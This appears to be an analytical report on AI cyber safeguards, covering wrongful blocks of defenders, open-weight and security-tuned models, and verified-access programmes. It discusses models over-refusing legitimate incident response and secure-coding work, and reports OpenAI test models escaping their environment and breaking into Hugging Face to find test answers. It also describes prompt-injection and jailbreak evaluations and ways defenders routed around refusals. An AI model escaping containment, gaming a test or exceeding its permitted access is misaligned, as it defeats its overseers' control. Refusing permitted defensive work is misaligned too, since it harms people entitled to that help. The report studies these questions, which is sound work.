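Anthropic has since extended strict filtering to more models. Opus 5.5 temporarily has a wider safety margin while Anthropic works to reduce wrongful blocks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved*, reports that Sonnet 5.5 was the first Sonnet model to ship with such limits, so programmers can no longer count on avoiding them by choosing a model below the top tier.

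Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.2 in November. Fable still has strong cyber safeguards, and organisations that need fewer restrictions can apply for verified access to Mythos. Anthropic tells Fable users to expect high fallback rates on cybersecurity work, even though the models can help with routine tasks. It charges for requests blocked before any output in biology and two other areas, where it says false positives are rarest, but not for those blocked by the cyber filter, so the cyber filter's false positive rate is presumably higher.

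## Incident reports and accounts from working defenders

Anthropic's figures on wrongful blocks don't measure how a block affects a security team during an attack. The best-documented case comes from Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and datasets for download. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into some of its internal systems, and the commercial models its security team tried first wouldn't do much of the investigation.

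### The Hugging Face investigation

The attack lasted from July 9 to July 13. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a dataset rigged to run code on one of the company's servers. It then collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend.

The intruder left a log of more than 17,000 events, and the security team wanted AI agents to read all of it. They first sent the material to leading commercial models through the providers' APIs. The material included many real attack commands, exploit payloads (the code that an exploit delivers) and traces of the channels the intruder had used to control the operation. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, as Hugging Face put it, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

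The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* specifies that this was a quantised version, which stores the model's parameters less precisely to save memory. The team used it to reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours rather than the usual days. That estimate doesn't show whether a commercial model would have done better if it had answered.

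At first, Hugging Face didn't name the models that blocked its work, as The Stack pointed out at the time. It named them on July 27 in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, which Willison (2026) calls extremely detailed. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work". The DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* gives the same names. The identification comes from Hugging Face, not from Anthropic.

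Anthropic's published policy for Fable 5 lists incident response, log analysis and malware reverse engineering among the uses that its filter isn't meant to block, so the filter should have let most of this work through. The attack began just over a week after Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's account, flags more benign requests. That classifier may have contributed to the problem, but it wouldn't obviously explain the trouble with Opus. It's also unclear how much of the problem came from a filter and how much from the models' training, since Hugging Face first wrote of blocks by the providers' safeguards and later of refusals by the models.

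The models in Campbell and colleagues' competition study did not refuse any requests about log analysis, but that category excluded log requests that mentioned subjects such as malware. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat a log full of attack commands.

The log was also dual-use. Most of the intruder's actions failed, and the investigators needed to know which ones had worked. An attacker whose exploit keeps failing would want to know the same thing, and could paste in the same commands and call them a log. A filter that reads only the text can't reliably tell the attacker from the investigators.

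### What the block cost, and what Hugging Face recommends

It isn't clear how much time Hugging Face lost. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, writes that the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed the response, but gives no figure. Hugging Face doesn't mention a delay in its disclosure and stresses how fast the analysis went. There was probably some delay, because the team tried the commercial models first and then had to set up GLM-5.2. But Hugging Face works with open-weight models every day, and a hospital or a small business would have much more trouble making the same switch.

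Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a capable model that they can run themselves before they need it. This avoids refusals and keeps the attacker's data and any stolen credentials inside the organisation, a benefit that would remain even if commercial models never refused anything.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also recommends the cheaper precaution of testing a commercial model on real malicious files before relying on it in an emergency. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, is sceptical of plans that depend on asking a provider for an exception: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Lee tells readers to discount his enthusiasm for a post-mortem of the incident because he co-wrote it. Hugging Face's team reviewed the post-mortem.

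Many organisations may be unable to run a model privately. One reader commenting on Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model, would be enough for a company without expensive hardware. Another replied that GLM-5.2 could run on four "sparks", presumably Nvidia's small desktop AI computers. In the same-model comparison from July, Qwen3.6-27B was poor at locating flaws. Reading an attack log is a different task, but a defender would want to test a model of that size carefully before relying on it.

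Hugging Face has a business interest in open models. Forlini (2026) notes in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has opposed US policies that would restrict them. Delangue told Fortune that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". The company is more restrained in its disclosure, where it writes that the episode isn't an argument against safety measures on hosted models. OpenAI, which has no obvious reason to promote a Chinese competitor, confirms part of the story. OpenAI (2026) writes in its statement on the incident that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open-source models when the two companies made contact.

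### The "safety penalty"

Talos generalizes from the Hugging Face case, using the term "safety penalty" for the time that defenders lose to safeguards designed for the general public. Talos argues that, until recently, the penalty was worth accepting because commercial models reasoned and wrote code so much better than open-weight ones. Now the newest commercial models have tighter safeguards, and open-weight models have closed most of the gap. Attackers can avoid the penalty by choosing a model that doesn't refuse.

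CyberDualEval supports the claim about refusals, since the open-weight models it tested refused almost nothing and most of the closed models refused many safe requests. But Talos offers no measurements showing that the gap in ability has closed. A security team that switches completely also loses any advantage the commercial model still has on the many tasks its filter would have allowed.

Talos describes four ways to avoid the penalty:

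| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Run a model on the organisation's own hardware | The organisation sets the rules | High cost, scarce chips and a need for specialist staff |
| Run a chosen model on rented hardware | No hardware to maintain | Dedicated capacity is often scarce, and shared capacity can bring the provider's filters back |
| Use a commercial model, and send refused requests to a second model | Keeps the commercial model for most work | The two models may interpret a request differently |
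| Share one model across an industry | Members split the cost and control the rules | Members have to agree on a policy, and all need the model at once in a sector-wide attack |

The third option looks like the best compromise for most teams, but it depends on software that recognises a refusal. A commercial model with safe-completion training may give general advice instead of refusing, and the software could then pass this on as an answer without querying the second model.

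Talos also recommends that organisations measure how often their models refuse. Such audits would be more informative than anecdotes because they would also count the requests that models answered. Talos is part of Cisco, which sells security products, and some of the article's language is stronger than its evidence. Talos writes that every refusal during a live incident "multiplies by zero", but Hugging Face finished its analysis with another model.

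### Developers who switched to open models

Two developers describe first-hand being blocked during routine work on their own software. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Ng (2026) asked two coding agents, Claude Code running Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, for a security review of OpenWorker, an open-source agent he had just released with a colleague. Codex mapped possible lines of attack fairly well but refused to go further. Fable's safeguards flagged the request, and Claude Code apparently tried to continue with a less capable model. Ng's team completed the review with GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, running inside OpenWorker.

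Ng argues that refusing to help people find flaws in their own code has no security benefit, since it's better for them to find a flaw before an attacker does. That is true if the code is theirs, but OpenWorker's code is public, so an attacker could have sent Fable the same files with the same request. Ng also has a product to promote. The article doesn't report what the open models found, so readers can't tell whether their review was as thorough as Fable's would have been.

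Fable 5's filter probably worked as intended when it blocked Ng's review, because Anthropic designed it to stop many searches for vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since relaxed this restriction for source code in Fable 5.1, so Ng's complaint about Claude may be out of date.

A later account suggests that the change didn't fully solve the problem. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026), the product engineer Herman Õunapuu describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to a product he works on. Claude found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, but when he told it to go ahead, the safeguards stopped it. Fixing a flaw is ordinary secure coding, which Anthropic classes as benign, so this looks like a filter error. Õunapuu doesn't say which Claude model he was using, and the filters differ between models.

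Õunapuu had also run into blocks when checking whether attackers could adapt published proofs of concept against his services. This is closer to exploit development, which Anthropic blocks on purpose. He knew he could apply for verified access, but objected to waiting several business days, handing over an identity document and losing any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. He switched to GLM 5.3 on servers in the EU, and the model demonstrated the flaw, helped fix it and checked that the fix worked.

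He does not appear to be selling a product, but he was furious when he wrote the post, and there is no record of the session for anyone else to check. He also asks why he needs to show identification to use this tool when he could buy a knife without it. The comparison leaves out how much of the work a capable model can do alone. The agent that attacked Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions in four days without a person directing it.

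These accounts don't show how often defenders get blocked. People have no reason to write about requests that go through, but a block during urgent work can easily prompt an angry post. Ten such posts could come from 20 blocked developers or from 200,000. Ng reports hearing from several security officers frustrated with closed models, but people with that complaint are the most likely to contact a well-known supporter of open models.

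The amount of coverage can also mislead, because Talos, SANS, Fortune and Ng all discuss the same case, the Hugging Face investigation. The accounts do show that current models can fail this way on legitimate defensive work, including work that the provider's own policy allows. In all three first-hand cases, the defenders finished the job with open-weight models, so the failures delayed and inconvenienced them but did not leave a system undefended. Someone who gave up after a block, or never found out that another model would help, might have lost much more, but would be less likely to write about it.

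### The case for keeping the restrictions

The intruder at Hugging Face turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software, so it had reduced their tendency to refuse and left off the classifiers it uses for customers. The models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

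Critics of safeguards usually omit that the attack happened while the safeguards were off. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, cited the case as a reason not to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle, Forlini reports. OpenAI claims in a section heading of its later technical report that its production safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) observes that the same category of safeguard caused problems on both sides, because OpenAI had loosened it for the attacking models and it then hindered the investigation.

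OpenAI concludes that companies have to develop advanced cyber abilities alongside stronger safeguards. It has an interest in saying so, since the alternative explanation is that it contained its test badly. SANS Internet Storm Center also warns that a company's report of its model escaping and hacking a partner is also advertising for the model. Even so, the incident is good evidence that a leading model without its usual restrictions can do serious damage. It's weaker evidence that attackers always have unrestricted models, because the attack came from an AI company's internal test, not from a criminal with a downloaded model.

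Hugging Face and OpenAI both favour giving defenders more access. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its verified access programme after the attack. OpenAI's Daybreak programme goes further. It now has a higher tier with a more advanced model, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

A breach in October 2026 points to a risk in this approach. Poireault (2026) reported in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* that an intrusion at OpenCode Console, a service connected with the OpenCode coding agent, may have exposed users' API keys for models from all three companies. An API key works like a password for software. If a stolen key belonged to an organisation with looser safeguards, the thief might be able to use the model under those safeguards until somebody cancelled the key.

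## Models and access programmes built for security work

Ng and Õunapuu finished their blocked security work by switching to general open-weight models. Defenders who expect refusals have two other options. One is to run a model trained on security material, which differs from a general model mostly in what it knows. The other is to prove their identity to the provider of a leading model in return for looser limits on what the model can do.

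### How developers train a security model

Developers usually build a security model by taking a general open-weight model and continuing its pretraining on security text, such as advisories, attack reports and tool manuals. They then instruction-tune it so that it can answer requests.

*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco built Foundation-Sec-8B this way from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The team's software crawled the web, starting from a list of security sites, and collected more than 4 terabytes of raw material. A small classifier, trained on 26,000 documents that a Google model had labelled, picked out the pages about security. Further cleaning left 5.1 billion tokens, about 0.6 percent of the original volume. The team lists restrictive commercial safeguards, scarce data and false output from models among the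 reasons security teams had been slow to adopt language models.

Cisco then turned this base model into a chat model using supervised fine-tuning and preference training (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025, *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*). The team relied on the earlier pretraining for security knowledge because previous research suggested that teaching a model new facts during fine-tuning makes it hallucinate more often.

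In *Primus*, Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025) at Trend Micro, a security company, started instead from the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it on about 2.8 billion tokens of security text, which improved its security knowledge, but afterwards it tended to continue the user's text rather than answer. To fix this, they tuned it on 835 examples of tasks such as explaining an alert or analysing a suspicious command. They then merged its parameters with those of the original Llama in a ratio of three to one. The merging may also have restored some of Llama's refusals, but they didn't test for that.

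In *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) put far more work into the second step. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base on 11.7 billion tokens, mixing in general educational text so the model would forget less. They then used language models to turn a curated collection of 28,637 documents into about 266,000 conversations. The collection includes penetration-testing write-ups and examples of attack code, which a cautious model might refuse to discuss.

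### Security and general scores

All three teams used the same 500 multiple-choice questions from CyberMetric and a test in which the model identifies a published vulnerability's CWE type from a description. Each cell of the table lists the parent model's score first.

| Model | Parent | Naming the CWE type (%) | CyberMetric (%) | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.0 → 72.0 | 84.8 → 84.8 | 61.7 → 59.3 (MMLU, a general-knowledge test) |
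| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.8 → 69.2 | 84.7 → 83.0 | 67.9 → 60.2 (MMLU) |
| Primus, merged | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 59.1 → 66.2 | 85.6 → 86.6 | 8.35 → 8.29 out of 10 (MT-Bench, a conversation test) |
| RedSage, base | Qwen3-8B-Base | 63.5 → 78.4 | 92.0 → 92.6 | 70.9 → 69.2 (average of six tests) |
| RedSage, instruct | Qwen3-8B | 54.0 → 76.7 | 88.6 → 89.8 | 65.9 → 73.3 (average of seven tests) |

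Every model improved by 7 to 23 points at naming CWE types but hardly changed on CyberMetric. The CWE test depends on detailed knowledge of one catalogue. All three training collections include vulnerability databases or catalogues of this kind, and they may contain some of the vulnerabilities in the test. The benefit is much less consistent for broader security knowledge. Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct scored below its parent model on four of the six security tests that Weerawardhena and colleagues ran.

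The headline figure for Primus is also easy to misread. Yu and colleagues report that continued pretraining raised their combined security score by 15.88 percent, from 2.29 to 2.66. The score is the sum of six test results minus the model's average error in predicting how severe a vulnerability is, and about half of the increase came from a reduction in that error. Gains on individual tests were more modest, with accuracy on questions for a professional security certificate, for example, rising from 70.7 to 72.3 percent. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026), a later overview, gives the gain as 15.88 percentage points, which makes it sound much bigger than it was.

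RedSage's instruct version beats Qwen3-8B by 5.6 points on the average of the security tests and by 7.4 on the average of the general ones. Most of the lead on the general tests comes from two tests of commonsense reasoning on which Qwen3-8B did unusually badly. On one of them, HellaSwag, Qwen3-8B scored 56.7 percent, while its own base model scored 79.6 and RedSage 79.0. So RedSage mostly avoided a loss that Alibaba's instruction tuning had caused. In the cleaner comparison, between base models, security training raised the security average by 3.8 points and lowered the general average by 1.6.

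Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct is the only one of these models with a reported coding score. It scored 84.3 percent on HumanEval, compared with 86.4 percent for its parent model. The 2.1-point drop is about as large as the differences that unrelated training changes produced in earlier experiments, so it is weak evidence on whether security training harms coding.

A larger general model can match or beat a smaller one trained for security. RedSage's instruct version averaged 81.3 percent on the security tests, while the general Qwen3-32B scored 82.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 86.3. Both the small models and GPT-5 are now well behind the frontier. The tests consist mainly of questions with short, fixed answers, so they don't measure whether a model can write a working patch or trace an intruder's activity in a log. A defender who needs a model for that work will probably do better with a bigger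 one.

### Whether specialised models refuse less

The papers on these models contain little about refusals. Kassianik and colleagues left out tests of behaviour because they wanted to measure knowledge. Suryanto and colleagues report no refusal rate among their main results. The other two teams tested responses to harmful prompts, but neither reports how often its model refuses legitimate security requests.

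Weerawardhena and colleagues gave Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct 400 prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The model refused or answered safely 92 percent of the time, much more often than its parent model, and 99 percent of the time with Meta's Llama Guard filter added. The researchers recommend using such a filter in production. Cisco hadn't given the model any dedicated safety training beyond basic instruction tuning, so a security model can evidently learn to refuse harmful requests without it. The model ships with default instructions, which users can change, and Cisco found that these improved safety.

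This result could be good or bad for defenders, because a model that refuses more harmful prompts may be better at telling them from legitimate ones, or it may refuse more of both. Only testing it on benign security prompts would show which. The report doesn't include such a test, which is odd because Cisco presented the model partly as an answer to restrictive commercial safeguards.

Yu and colleagues tested Primus with Garak, a tool that probes models for unsafe behaviour, and concluded that Primus didn't differ significantly from Llama. Their table doesn't fit that conclusion very well. Llama scored 14.3 percent and Primus 29.0 percent on requests to generate malware, and Llama scored 29.0 percent and Primus 41.7 percent on one group of attempts to get around safeguards. The paper doesn't explain whether a higher score is safer, so Primus could be noticeably more or less cautious than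 Llama.

WhiteRabbitNeo's developers set out to make an uncensored model for offensive security. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, the 8B version scored within 0.6 points of Llama 3.1 8B on all four security benchmarks. Even if it refused fewer requests, these scores show little or no gain in security knowledge.

### When security training weakens safeguards

Security training can also make a model easier to misuse. ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025), in *CyberLLMInstruct*, fine-tuned seven open models on 54,928 pairs of security instructions and responses. About a third of the data concerns malware and a quarter concerns phishing and other deception. The dataset deliberately includes some directly malicious material, such as harmful code and techniques for avoiding detection.

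They then attacked each model before and after training. Software created prompts for 25 kinds of weakness and disguised each in 11 ways, for example by encoding the text, which gave 275 attacks. A language model rated the responses from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure). The table shows the results for prompt injection, in which an attacker words the input to change the model's behaviour, and for the 10,000-question version of CyberMetric.

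| Model | Prompt injection, before | Prompt injection, after | CyberMetric, before (%) | CyberMetric, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 Mini 3.8B | 0.88 | 0.40 | 4.8 | 19.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 74.8 | 88.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.87 | 0.30 | 54.1 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.92 | 0.35 | 36.0 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.95 | 0.15 | 71.3 | 88.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.25 | 43.3 | 59.8 |
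| Llama 2 70B | 0.85 | 0.20 | 66.1 | 74.8 |

Security scores fell for every model in every category, while knowledge scores rose. The drop in security scores is too large and consistent to be noise, but the gain in knowledge is less certain. CyberMetric questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent, yet Phi 3 Mini scored below that even after training. Some models were clearly failing to give their answers in a readable form, and fine-tuning may have fixed that as well as teaching them about security.

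The experiment can't show that security knowledge itself is the problem, because the training data contains compliant answers to malicious requests, which teach the model to comply. ElZemity and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the malicious examples from that of the benign ones. An earlier study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), found that 100 or fewer harmful examples could largely remove a model's safety training, and that even fine-tuning on benign data weakened it somewhat. ElZemity and colleagues also trained for ten passes over their data, which is a lot of training on a narrow subject.

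Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, by contrast, handled harmful prompts better than its parent model. Cisco built the model's chat behaviour from scratch with varied data, rather than training a finished model on attack material. The two results therefore don't conflict, and they suggest that the choice of training examples matters more than their subject.

The scores in *CyberLLMInstruct* cover problems such as misinformation and runaway output as well as harmful help, so they aren't refusal rates. The study also had no benign prompts. A drop from 0.95 to 0.15 therefore doesn't mean that the model became more useful to a penetration tester. It could mean that a malicious instruction hidden in a log file would now take over the tester's assistant.

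### OpenAI's three levels of access

In May 2026, OpenAI set out three levels of access to GPT-5.5 for different users. The last column is based on two example requests that OpenAI published. The first is to write an exploit for a known flaw, and the second is to test that exploit by running a harmless command on a live website.

| Access | Intended use | Response in OpenAI's example |
|---|---|---|
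| GPT-5.5, default | general work and programming | declines to write the exploit |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | code review, sorting vulnerabilities by urgency, malware analysis, writing detection rules, checking patches | writes the exploit and tries it on a local server, but declines to test the live site |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | authorised penetration testing, simulated attacks, controlled tests of whether a flaw is exploitable | builds a tool to attack the live site and tries it on a test server |

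Trusted Access for Cyber mostly loosens the filter. OpenAI says verified users get fewer refusals from its classifiers, but its safeguards still block stealing credentials, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems. Without Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 itself writes the reply that declines the first request and offers safer tools. It writes the exploit once the user has access, so approval apparently affects the model's own behaviour too, though OpenAI doesn't explain how.

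OpenAI says GPT-5.5-Cyber is "primarily trained to be more permissive on security-related tasks" and isn't intended to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. It warns that the model may not beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. By OpenAI's account, then, GPT-5.5 already had the skills a penetration tester needs, but its training and safeguards kept testers from using them.

The hospital's security engineer would need only the middle level to check whether a patch works. A penetration tester hired by the hospital to attack its systems would need the top level, which OpenAI at first limited to a preview for defenders responsible for critical infrastructure, with stricter checks and monitoring for misuse.

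### Anthropic's narrower programmes

Anthropic was stricter at that point, giving only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*. Some of them also belonged to Project Glasswing, a group whose members share what they learn from testing the model. Axios also reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had similar abilities. There was little meaningful difference between them in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, where Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two.

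Most defenders who use Claude have to rely on the Cyber Verification Program instead. It loosens the safeguards for people with a legitimate defensive purpose, but Anthropic offers it only for the Opus models, not Fable. When Fable's filter blocks a cyber request, Opus 4.8 normally answers, while blocked biology requests go to the newer Opus 5. An approved defender therefore gets looser limits on an older, weaker model. This keeps access to Mythos-level abilities restricted, as Anthropic intends, but it doesn't help with a problem that only the stronger model could solve.

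Organisations can now apply for verified access to Mythos. For Fable, Anthropic says only that it plans to consider ways to open some access for defensive security work, and that details on who can apply will follow.

### Changes at OpenAI since August

TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that in August OpenAI divided its Daybreak programme into a Blue tier and a Red tier and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for approved users. GPT-6 Cyber followed on November 5. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* lists Daybreak Red as OpenAI's highest level of cyber access and says that customers at that level still need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. It also gives February 1, 2027 as the retirement date for the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview.

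Unlike the May model, GPT-6 Cyber is meant to be more skilled as well as less likely to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* explains that the company trained the model to find flaws that attackers could use, confirm that they are real, and keep to the limits set for each job. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model scored 48.5 percent on ExploitGym, OpenAI's test of exploiting a given vulnerability, up from 32.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Both models are for approved users, so most of that gain probably comes from greater skill.

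The model also reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol is a general model, so this larger gap may reflect both better skills and fewer refusals.

OpenAI rates the new model's cyber abilities as Critical on its own risk scale, one level above its rating for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of approved customers can use it at first because of concerns about misuse. OpenAI plans to extend access to everyone in Daybreak Red. In May, Axios contrasted OpenAI's open approach with Anthropic's restrictive one, but that contrast has become less clear at the top level.

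### Exclusion, delay, privacy and misuse

The strictest access levels favour large organisations. OpenAI requires Daybreak Red customers to use single sign-on, which lets an employer manage all its staff's logins in one place. A freelance tester is unlikely to have this. Individuals could join Trusted Access for Cyber, but from June those who wanted its most permissive models had to turn on extra account security. Users can download a model such as RedSage without applying for access.

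Delays in getting access matter most during an attack. Õunapuu complained of having to wait several business days for approval, and Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme only after its break-in. Verified access therefore helps in an emergency only if a team applied beforehand. To some extent, teams also need to prepare local models in advance, because they take time to set up and test.

A local model is better for privacy because, as Hugging Face pointed out, attack logs and credentials stay inside the organisation. Suryanto and colleagues note that a model of RedSage's size runs on consumer hardware. With verified access, the provider receives the data and may check it for signs of misuse. Providers can't easily give up this monitoring because it is part of what makes looser limits acceptable.

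Verified access checks who the user is, and its main weakness is that a verified user can still attack the wrong target. In OpenAI's example, nothing in the request shows that the user has permission to test the live site. To reduce this risk, OpenAI approves uses in advance and monitors for abuse, and it has also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the agreed scope. Stolen accounts are another risk. Stronger logins help, but they don't protect an API key that someone has copied, as may have happened in the OpenCode breach.

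Nobody monitors open models for misuse. Kassianik and colleagues argue that serious attackers already have the computing power and data to train their own models, so releasing one mainly helps defenders. That is probably true of governments and large criminal groups, but it's less convincing for everyone else, since ElZemity and colleagues needed less than two days and a single high-end processor to fine-tune each of their models, and a finished model saves an attacker even that time and hardware. However, an 8-billion-parameter model that is good at naming CWE types adds little to what attackers can do with the much stronger general models already available for download.

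In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), OpenAI bases its case for wider access on a "defender's window", a limited period in which defenders can use advanced AI before strong offensive abilities become widely available. If OpenAI is right, slow approvals are harmful, because a hospital that gets access after the window closes has lost most of the benefit. But the window lasts only while attackers lack the same abilities, which is also an argument for careful checks.

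### Evidence of results

The best evidence that these models help defenders comes from Firefox. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber produced evidence and reproducible tests for 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classified as high severity. It also showed that 30 known problems were worse than previously thought. Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports. The figures come from OpenAI, but the severity ratings and fixes come from Mozilla, which has no reason to exaggerate the model's abilities. Because Firefox has a skilled security team, the results don't show what ordinary approved customers have achieved.

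The clearest evidence on the access programmes is still that GPT-6 Astra completes a much larger share of exploit requests once a user has approval. This shows how much approval changes the model's output, but not how much it helps defenders. OpenAI's announcement of the three levels says that testers had used GPT-5.5-Cyber to validate serious vulnerabilities, but gives no numbers. Neither that announcement nor Anthropic's guidance for Fable users reports how many applicants the company turns down, how long approval takes or how often approved users abuse their access. Without those figures, it's hard to tell whether the checks are too strict or too loose.

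A security team can combine these options. Cisco, which built Foundation-Sec, is also one of OpenAI's security partners, and its head of security and trust says that models like GPT-5.5 have sped up the company's incident investigations. A hospital could do the same on a smaller scale, using a local model for patient data and attack logs and sending harder problems that contain nothing confidential to a stronger model.
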